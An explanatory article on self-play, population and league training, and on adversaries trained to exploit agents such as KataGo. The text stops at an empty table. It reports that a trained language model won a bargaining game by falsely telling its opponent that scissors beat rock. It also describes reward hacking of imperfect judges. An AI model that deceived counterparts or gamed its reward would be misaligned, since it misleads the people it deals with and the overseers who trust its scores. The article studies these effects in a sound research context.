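# Self-play and population training as a route to robust strategic skill in language agents

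## What is self-play, and what would make a strategic player robust?

Self-play trains a program to compete by having it play against copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts both current copies and past versions as opponents. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved this way in the 1950s, as did AlphaZero, which later reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. Since 2023, researchers have applied self-play to language models, the systems behind chatbots, in text games, negotiation and debate, and to train them to resist manipulation.

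All of these tasks involve an opponent. A negotiator, or a program that guards a computer system, faces people who watch how it behaves and adapt, so a good record against past opponents can be misleading. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many celebrated game-playing systems earned their reputations against fixed programs or in a few matches against human experts, and that it is unclear how their policies would perform against an opponent trying to exploit them.

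*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly such an opponent can appear. In its experiment, two players divide coins over several rounds. Each draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values every coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both propose shares simultaneously. The researchers trained a small model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger open model from OpenAI, running at low reasoning effort. The small model did badly for about 50 training steps, then began to take more and more of the coins. It did this in part by falsely telling GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the larger share, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

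A player is robust, as the term is used here, if an opponent trained specifically to beat it gains little from that training. Game theory provides an exact definition of this idea.

### Games, policies and best responses

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions available to each, rules that determine the results of those actions, and a payoff for each player. A policy is a player's rule for assigning a probability to each available action, given what the player has observed so far. In poker, for example, a policy gives the probability of folding, calling or raising, given the player's cards and the betting so far. For a language model, the actions are pieces of text, and the policy is the model itself.

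Reinforcement learning is the usual way to improve a policy. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely, without anyone having to label the right move. In a fixed environment, a better policy is one that collects more reward. With a second player, we can only say how good a policy is against a particular opponent. We therefore write u(π, σ) for the average payoff to a player who uses policy π when the other player uses policy σ.

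In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one side's gain equals the other's loss, so the opponent receives −u(π, σ). In a general-sum game both sides can gain or lose together, as when a buyer and a seller would each prefer some deal to none. The coin game above is general-sum, because over many rounds both players do best if every coin goes to whoever values it more.

A best response to π is the policy that scores highest against it. In a zero-sum game this is the σ that makes u(π, σ) as small as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by changing alone:

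u(π′, σ) ≤ u(π, σ) ≤ u(π, σ′), for every alternative π′ and σ′.

Two-player zero-sum games have a special property, which John von Neumann's minimax theorem established. The most that one player can secure when the opponent knows the policy and replies perfectly is equal to the least to which the opponent can hold that player when the roles are reversed:

max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of u(π, σ) = v.

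The number v is the value of the game. Exploitability is then the distance between this value and what a policy earns in the worst case, the definition that *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) uses:

exploitability(π) = v − min over σ of u(π, σ).

Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for every other. Conventions differ for reporting the exploitability of a pair of policies. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, average the two players' exploitabilities, while Ding adds them, so the figure for the same pair can be twice as large in one work as in another.

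### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

Rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, has a value of 0 because it treats both players alike. If a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and the opponent makes the same move every round, the average payoff per round is the sum of three terms.

| Opponent always plays | Payoff from rock (50%) | Payoff from paper (30%) | Payoff from scissors (20%) | Average per round |
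|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Paper | −0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Scissors | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.2 |

Constant paper is the best response, and the player loses an average of 0.3 per round against it. An opponent who mixes moves cannot do better, because the player's result against any mixture is a weighted average of the three rows, which cannot be lower than the worst row. The exploitability of the policy is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. The other two rows are positive, so if the player had met only opponents who favour rock or scissors, its record would look excellent and would not reveal the weakness against paper.

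If the player instead chooses each move one third of the time, they win a third of the rounds against any fixed move, tie a third and lose a third, for an average of 0. The exploitability is also 0, so an opponent gains nothing from knowing the policy perfectly.

Uniform play also wins nothing on average, even against someone who always plays rock, when constant paper would earn one point per round. Punishing weak opponents and staying safe against strong ones are separate skills, so *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures both, using 43 old tournament programs as opponents, some of them deliberately weak. Several learning methods found good counter-strategies in this benchmark but still lost to the best programs. The two skills conflict less in richer games such as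 poker, because opponents who blunder lose money even to a player who doesn't try to exploit them.

### What equilibrium promises, and whether self-play gets there

Many games favour one seat, as chess is thought to favour White, so v need not be 0. A player with an equilibrium policy for each seat averages at least v in one and at least −v in the other, which comes to at least (v − v)/2 = 0 over alternating seats. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy therefore cannot lose on average over alternating seats, though it can lose a particular game through bad luck. This holds against any opponent, including one who has spent years studying the policy. The main theoretical attraction of self-play is that if training ends at an equilibrium, the designers need not have foreseen the opponents.

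*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) notes that this guarantee no longer holds when there are more than two players or when payoffs do not sum to a constant, which matters a great deal for bargaining. The guarantee also applies only to equilibrium policies, which self-play may or may not produce.

In the simplest form of self-play, each new policy is a best response to the one before. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first policy always plays rock, the next always plays paper, the next always plays scissors, and then the cycle repeats forever. Every one of these policies has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, even though each beats its predecessor and progress seems steady. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if such a sequence settles, it settles on an equilibrium, but also gives an example where it never settles,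 even though the game has no hidden information.

Over a full cycle, however, rock, paper and scissors each appear a third of the time, so the average of these bad policies is the equilibrium. For some self-play algorithms, the average policy provably approaches equilibrium. One is counterfactual regret minimisation, which underlies much of the progress in computer poker. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the policy did. It then plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. As Schmid and colleagues explain, the error of the average policy after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

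How far practice falls short depends on the algorithm and the game. Ding compared several methods on six two-player video games, then trained a new opponent, called an exploiter, to beat each finished agent. In a boxing game, the exploiter beat the best agent from plain self-play by about 99 points. That agent had learned to hide in a corner, which works only against opponents that don't find it there. The exploiter trained against the best agent from a method that explicitly computes equilibria during training lost by about 90 points. Plain self-play was exploitable in five of the six games, the exception being a simple volleyball game. Results were more encouraging in *Liar's Poker*, a bluffing game, where *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested saved copies of a self-play agent from different stages of training. In a three-player version, exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against a copy with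 10,000 training steps, and progressively less against later copies.

Exploitability is defined by the best possible opponent, which nobody can compute in large games. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls even estimating a best response during training intractable for Stratego, a board game with concealed pieces. Researchers instead train an exploiter, whose gains set only a lower limit on what the best opponent could gain, so a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. For example, Ding's exploiter scored slightly below zero against a known equilibrium in two small test games, where a true best response would have scored exactly zero.

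### Language models and the trouble with randomness

Rock-paper-scissors shows why an equilibrium policy often has to be random, but a language model can choose predictably even though it generates text by sampling. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six current models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. When the prizes favoured neither choice, Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered, picked whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies in the matching role. Its choices looked evenly split only because Foster had varied the order of the options, and an opponent who knew the order could have won every round.

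Telling a model the right probabilities did not help much. When asked to choose between two options with stated, unequal chances, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the likelier option every time. A model that treated the 50-30-20 policy above this way would always play rock, and its exploitability would rise from 0.3 to 1. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may be part of the cause. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models with that training were more predictable at rock-paper-scissors than models without it.

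Access to a random number generator largely fixed the problem when Foster prescribed the probabilities. In the game itself, the models had to decide whether to use the generator, and several often didn't. An informed opponent could still earn roughly 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, averaged over all the versions of the game that Foster ran. Finding a sound policy and carrying it out are therefore separate problems for language agents.

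### Four things a training setup needs

Training by play requires an opponent, rules, a way to score the outcome, and a world that responds to the players' actions. Self-play supplies only the opponent. The standard formal model, the Markov game, describes the rest. In Ding's presentation, it lists the possible states, the actions open to each player, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function for each player. All of this must exist before an agent can play against a copy of itself.

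For chess, one short program provides the rules, the world and the score. The rules fully describe the world, so when a bishop takes a knight, the knight leaves the board and nothing else happens. When a company negotiates to buy steel, the rules cover only who may sign and what counts as a binding offer. The score depends on whether the price was good for steel of that quality, and the world includes whether the supplier delivers on time. Two copies of a language model can haggle over the contract a million times without producing any information about late deliveries.

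Three kinds of tool can fill the gaps. A verifier is a program or procedure that reliably determines whether an outcome counts as success. For example, two people who carefully check a finished sudoku will always agree on whether it is correct. A simulator supplies the rules and consequences of a world in which agents can practise. A flight simulator shows a pilot that the aircraft stalls at a given speed, but something else has to grade the landing. Where no verifier exists, a judge, which may be a person or another model, decides the reward by giving an opinion, as a teacher does when marking an essay.

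The value of the equilibrium guarantee depends on which of them is used. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats attacks on a chatbot as a zero-sum game between an attacker, who writes prompts, and a defender, who answers them. It proves that a defender at equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely, but acknowledges that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Because the payoff is a trained reward model's rating, a defender could be at equilibrium and still give harmful answers that the reward model rates as safe.

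*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed self-play studies of language models and found them concentrated in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a verifier such as a symbolic checker or a compiler can settle whether an answer works. The paper also tested nine models as judges on 150 hard cases, in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54% without written criteria and from 64 to 84% with them. Even with criteria, the best judge preferred the wrong answer in about one hard case out of six. Such errors allow reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what it was meant to measure. Self-play against such a judge rewards whichever copy finds those cases first.

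## How did self-play reach superhuman play, and why were populations of opponents added?

Board games, poker and video games come with rules, scoring and an environment to act in, which many tasks for language agents lack. Their history therefore shows what self-play can do when everything except the opponent is already provided.

An early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. As the program played against itself, it adjusted each estimate towards the next one, and the last estimate towards the actual result. It eventually played almost as well as the best human players.

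### AlphaZero, step by step

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaZero surpassed the strongest existing programs in all three games. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Until then, the best chess programs had scored positions using features that strong human players helped design, such as pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero learned everything beyond the rules by playing against itself.

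The program has a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The network takes a board position s as its input and produces a probability for each move, written p, and a number v that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win:

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

The parameters start at random values, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search made up of many simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet explored, where the network supplies a new estimate. Along the way, the program favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good estimates so far, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. The share of simulations that begin with each available move gives a new set of probabilities, π.

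The search probabilities, π, are usually better than the network's own because they account for the positions each move leads to. Suppose the network assigns 50%, 30% and 20% to three moves, but the search finds good continuations after the second. If 25, 70 and 5 of 100 simulations pass through the three moves, π is 25%, 70% and 5%.

AlphaZero picks moves for both sides from π. When the game ends, the rules determine the outcome z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The program then adjusts θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

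l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖², where the sum runs over the available moves.

The term (z − v)² penalises poor predictions of the outcome. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, it equals (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The sum penalises differences between the network's probabilities and those from the search. In the example it adds 1.10 to the loss, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's 25%, 70% and 5%. The last term, in which c is a constant, keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to fit accidents of particular games.

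The network thus learns to immediately choose moves that previously took a search to find. The next search starts from this better network and finds even better moves, which become the new training target.

AlphaZero trained for about 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 16 more to train the network. It then played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion chess program, with three hours per game and a little extra time for each move. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% of its Go games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) had earlier reported a 100-game match at one minute per move, in which Stockfish won no games.

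AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It also beat Stockfish from each of the most popular human openings, so its skill extended beyond the positions it tended to reach on its own. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program that was both general and strong. Go is the strongest example, because scientists had never found successful hand-written rules of thumb for it.

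AlphaZero needed exact rules, perfect information and an unambiguous winner. Its search follows many possible continuations before each move, so the program needs the exact position that each move produces. Both players can see the whole board, so the position s contains everything relevant to the choice of move. The rules also determine the outcome z. If a fallible judge had decided the winner instead, its errors would have distorted the value estimates, then the searches that depend on them, and then the move probabilities that the network learned from those searches.

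### Why the latest copy can be a poor teacher

AlphaZero always generated its training games with the latest version of its network. The earlier AlphaGo Zero used the best version so far, and replaced it only when a new version won more than 55% of the games between them. Both methods rely on the assumption that a player that beats the current version is also better in general.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, work out when this holds. Let φ(v, w) be the probability that player v beats player w, minus one half. A game is transitive if every player has a rating f such that

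φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In a transitive game, any change that improves a learner's results against one opponent improves them against all. The choice of opponent still matters in practice, because a learner that wins almost every game gets little information about what to improve. Self-play suits these games because a copy of the learner is always as skilled as the learner itself.

The opposite extreme is a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, in which each player's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others. Self-play only cycles through strategies in such a game, because beating the latest version never makes a player stronger overall.

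Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. For example, player A might beat B in 80% of games, B might beat C in 80%, and A and C might split their games evenly. Each player's rating is their average win rate against all three players, counting play against oneself as a tie, minus 50%. The ratings are +10 percentage points for A, 0 for B and −10 for C.

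| Pairing | Win rate minus 50% | Difference in ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +30 | +10 | +20 |
| B against C | +30 | +10 | +20 |
| C against A | 0 | −20 | +20 |

The remainder is purely cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A league table would rank C last without showing that C is competitive against the leader.

Even chess and Go contain very long cycles of strategies. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves this by numbering a set of strategies and having players use their early moves, before the result is settled, as a code. Each player signals the number of its own strategy, decodes the opponent's, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a table prepared in advance. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through every strategy.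 In noughts and crosses, players can exchange enough information for 47 such strategies. In Go, they can exchange at least 1,000 bits using only half the board, so the game has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

Because nobody who wants to win plays like this, Czarnecki and colleagues place these cycles among mediocre strategies and propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at the same level that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play, where few weaknesses remain. The proof establishes only that the cycles exist, but experiments on nine games found the spinning-top shape in all of them.

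If the hypothesis is right, self-play is most likely to cycle at intermediate skill levels, and training against a population can get it past them. In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats the other three, a learner that only has to beat its latest self can cycle through rock, paper and scissors indefinitely without finding the fourth move. If it must beat stored copies of all three at once, only the fourth move works. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this for training that repeatedly finds a policy that beats every member of the population and replaces an old member with it. Such training makes progress as long as the population has at least as many members as there are strategies at the lowest skill level it occupies. Where a level contains many strategies, that may require a very large population.

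### Fictitious play and Policy-Space Response Oracles

The simplest remedy for cycling is to keep earlier policies as opponents. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each new policy is a best response to an equal mixture of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock, then always chooses the best reply to the mixture of all its earlier policies, switching to the new reply when two are equally good. Its first ten policies are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper. The learner still goes round the cycle, but the mixture is now four rocks, three papers and three scissors. An opponent who knows this mixture can gain at most 0.1 per round, by always playing paper, compared with 1 per round against any single policy.

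The drawback is repetition. The run above contains three identical scissors policies in a row, each of which would need its own expensive training run in a large game. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general method, Policy-Space Response Oracles or PSRO, that allows a more selective choice of mixture. It works as follows:

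1. Play the policies found so far against one another, and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to compute a mixture, which assigns a probability to each policy.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from this mixture, so that it approximates a best response.
4. Add the new policy to the collection and start again.

Familiar methods differ only in how they choose the mixture. If all the weight goes to the latest policy, the result is the cycling form of self-play. Equal weights on all past policies give fictitious play. A Nash equilibrium of the table gives double oracle, an older algorithm for two-player games. With this last choice and a collection that initially contains only rock, PSRO solves rock-paper-scissors in three rounds:

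| Round | Policies in the collection | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | +1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | +1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | No move does better than another | 0 |

In round 2, rock gets no weight because it loses to paper. Plain self-play would have discarded it, but here it stays in the collection and becomes useful again when scissors is added. The final product is the mixture, and the player draws a policy from it before each game. Each of the three policies is still just as exploitable on its own.

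Rock-paper-scissors is a worst case for PSRO, which had to collect every move in the game before it could stop. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria in many longer games involve a much smaller share of the possible strategies. However, the payoff table has Kⁿ entries for n players with K policies each, so ten policies for each of six players require a million entries. A policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may also play very badly in situations that the mixture never produces, so the researchers give every policy in the collection at least a small probability. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) adapts the approach to policies that language models generate.

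Balduzzi and colleagues compared these methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins the most areas wins the game. Given the same training budget, populations trained against equal or equilibrium mixtures performed far better than the final agent from self-play. The researchers then treated all the agents that self-play had produced along the way as a population too. In Blotto, this population slightly outperformed the other two, because the earlier agents had useful strategies that the final agent had lost. In a second game, about placing servers near customers, the self-play population still came last, though by a smaller margin than the final agent alone.

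The best method in both games was a variant of PSRO that trains each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against opponents it already beats or ties. Training agents to fix their weaknesses instead can make the population less varied, because rock trained against paper becomes more like scissors, and paper trained against scissors becomes more like rock.

### Poker: hidden cards and averaged policies

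AlphaZero relies on a network that assigns a value to each position, and this fails when information is hidden. In poker, the same bet can come from a strong hand or a bluff, so the value of a situation depends on how the opponent would have played every hand they might hold. Poker programs treat all situations that look identical to the player as one decision and average over the possible hidden cards.

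Counterfactual regret minimisation improves the policy at each such decision. Suppose a player facing a bet starts by folding, calling or raising with equal probability. Averaged over the opponent's possible hands, folding would earn −1 chip, calling +1 and raising −2, so the policy earns −2/3. An action's regret is how much more it would earn than the policy, which is −1/3 for folding, +5/3 for calling and −4/3 for raising. Only calling has a positive regret, so the player always calls in the next training iteration.

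The opponent, learning in the same way, may respond by bluffing less. If folding now earns −1, calling −3 and raising −4, the new regrets are +2, 0 and −1. The running totals are then 5/3 for both folding and calling and negative for raising, so the player next folds half the time and calls half the time.

The current policy can keep swinging like this, so the program plays the average of its policies. In a simple average over the three rounds above, it would fold 28% of the time, call 61% and raise 11%. The full algorithm gives more weight to rounds in which the player was more likely to reach the decision. The average serves the same purpose as a population, but the program doesn't have to store past policies as separate opponents.

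According to Lanctot and colleagues, regret minimisation scales very well in fully known games with two directly opposed players, provided that experts simplify the game first. It was a major component of Libratus, an expert-level program for no-limit poker, and DeepStack combined it with deep learning. Like AlphaZero, these programs needed exact rules and an unambiguous payoff.

### AlphaStar's league

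StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player sees only part of the map and chooses from about 10^26 possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program trained to play the game. The paper's central innovation, league training, adds agents whose only purpose is to find weaknesses in other agents.

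AlphaStar first had to learn from people. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it clumsily tries aircraft, and random experiments are very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%. This network alone ranked above 84% of human players. Every agent in the league started as a copy of it, and later training penalized the agent whenever its choices departed from the original's. In some games, the main agents also received rewards for following a construction order sampled from a human game, which kept a wide range of human strategies in play.

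The league had twelve learning agents, divided equally among the three species, or "races", that a StarCraft player can choose. Each agent regularly added frozen copies of itself to the league, which contained almost 900 players after 44 days. The agents had different roles:

- **Main agents** (three) were the intended product. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past members of the league, and 15% against past exploiters and old opponents that they had forgotten how to beat. They never restarted.
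- **Main exploiters** (three) looked for weaknesses in the main agents. If an exploiter was winning less than 20% of its games against them, it spent half its time on their older versions, which were easier to beat. Once it had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or run out of time, it left a frozen copy in the league and restarted from the human-trained network.
- **League exploiters** (six) looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat. They played against all past members, and restarted with a probability of 25% each time they left a copy behind.

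The exploiters did not need to be good all-round players. A surprise attack that worked only against the current main agent still exposed a real weakness, and a frozen copy of the exploiter stayed in the league until the main agents learned to counter it. Restarting the exploiters encouraged each new one to find a different attack.

An equal mixture of 900 opponents would let a main agent ignore one rare attack, because losing to it would hardly affect the average. It would also waste games on opponents the agent always beats. The league therefore samples opponents in proportion to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against the opponent and a higher p concentrates games on the hardest ones. With p = 2 and three opponents, the calculation is:

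| Win rate against opponent | (1 − win rate)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01/0.90 ≈ 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25/0.90 ≈ 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.64/0.90 ≈ 71% |

An opponent that the agent always beats gets no games. The rule pushes the agent to improve its worst result rather than its average, which brings training closer to what exploitability measures. For an agent that loses to almost everyone, the league instead uses x(1 − x), which favours evenly matched opponents. The same three opponents would then get 18%, 50% and 32% of the games.

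This emphasis on weaknesses is the opposite of what worked best for Balduzzi and colleagues, but their aim was a varied population. DeepMind wanted a single strong agent for each race and relied on the exploiters and the human games for variety.

### What the league added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the components of their method separately, in shorter training runs with one map and one race. They measured strength with Elo ratings, where a larger gap means the higher-rated player is more likely to win. StarCraft's built-in "very easy" and "elite" computer opponents scored 418 and 603. To measure forgetting, they also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

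| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, with priority for the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play learned faster than fictitious play, but it forgot earlier skills and ended with a losing record against at least one earlier version of itself. Fictitious play did not have this problem. Mixing the two equally also prevented the forgetting, which was the main benefit, since the mixture was rated only 21 points higher than self-play.

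Exploiters increased strength more. Adding main exploiters to the half-and-half mixture raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The same two additions raised a separate measure of how well the whole league withstands exploitation from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

Human data mattered more than either. Without it, the rating was 149, well below the "very easy" built-in opponent's. Starting from the human-trained network raised it to 1,020, adding the penalty for departing from that network raised it to 1,400, and adding the sampled human strategies raised it to 1,540. Much longer training might have narrowed the gap, but the league's success depended heavily on strategies that people had already invented, and a new task may have no comparable record of expert play.

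The full league also showed some of the structure that the spinning-top hypothesis predicts. The researchers counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The main agents also improved over time against held-out agents trained to follow particular human strategies, such as an early attack with flying units.

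In its final test, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official online ladder. Its speed and view of the map were limited in ways a professional player had approved. It won 25 of 30 games as one race and 18 of 30 as each of the other two. With all three races, it placed above 99.8% of ranked players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not measure how vulnerable AlphaStar would be to opponents who played it repeatedly. Because it played anonymously, its opponents had little opportunity to study it.

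A league also needs a lot of computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce AlphaStar's method with less. Training an exploiter for as many steps as DeepMind had used would have taken more than ten days each time, so the researchers tried shorter periods. The main agent learns from exploiters only if they can beat it, but these were too weak to catch up because the main agent had been training without interruption. The problem grew worse as training continued.

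### OpenAI Five's simpler mix

OpenAI chose a much simpler set of opponents for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five defend their bases. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It had no exploiters and did not start by training on human games. Some of the variety in training came from randomising the characters in each game and the items they bought.

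The developers instead supplied human knowledge through the reward. A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions, and it is hard to tell from the final result which of them were good. The developers therefore used their familiarity with the game to add rewards for events such as collecting resources, and found these important for successful training. They subtracted the opposing team's reward to keep the game zero-sum. They also scripted some decisions by hand, including the order in which characters bought items, and supported only 17 of the 117 characters.

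After ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. One match is little evidence of how a program handles unusual play, so OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to find out whether creative opponents could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and still about 99% if the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned are excluded. The 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once. Four days is a short time to study an opponent, and researchers who later trained programs specifically to defeat superhuman self-play systems had more success.

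## Can players trained this way still be beaten by a dedicated opponent?

A dedicated opponent can beat players trained this way in many cases, even though that opponent would often lose to a beginner. Researchers usually check for this with a best-response test, in which they freeze the trained agent (the victim) and train another agent (the exploiter, or adversary) solely to beat it.

Freezing the victim makes the adversary's task much simpler, because the victim's behaviour becomes part of the environment. Suppose that the game moves from state s to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b) when the adversary plays a and the victim plays b. If the victim follows a fixed policy π, the adversary faces a one-player problem in which

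T_adv(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b), where the sum runs over the victim's actions b.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can then search for a good policy. The policy it finds, σ̂, may not be the best response, and the best response does at least as well, so

exploitability(π) ≥ v − u(π, σ̂).

In Go, when the players alternate colours, v corresponds to winning half the games. An adversary that wins 97% of games holds the victim to 3%, so the victim's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. An adversary that wins 20% gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. The victim may be hard to exploit, or the adversary may have trained too briefly or got stuck.

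*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) tested its method of training opponents in small games, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, and the results converged to the correct values. Opponents trained this way also learned to exploit a version of AlphaZero, though that game was too large to calculate an exact value for comparison.

### Simulated bodies

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested this on simulated robots that compete in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The victims had learned by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many. It could observe the victim's actions but had no access to the victim's network.

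In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers fed the runner a constant, false reading of the blocker's position. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but against the normal blocker, blinding raised its losses from 47% to 78%. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so the adversary had to find particular postures that disrupted the runner's play, rather than just behave strangely.

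The attack worked less well when the adversary had less freedom. In sumo, where a wrestler loses by falling, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than normal opponents did. The attack was also much weaker with four-legged bodies, which have fewer joints for the victim to observe.

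Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary had to use a different method, lying on the ground to trip the runner.

### The attack on KataGo

Those robots were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

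The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters, which they call gray-box access. Their adversary began with random parameters and first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, then versions that searched more before each move. The adversary's tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary used only 0.13% as much training compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules for computer play. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

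Researchers repeated the attack against the patched program, training a new adversary with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human amateur would capture the small group inside the ring first.

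The attack also worked against KataGo without the patch. The adversary used at most 600 visits (tree-search simulations) per move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
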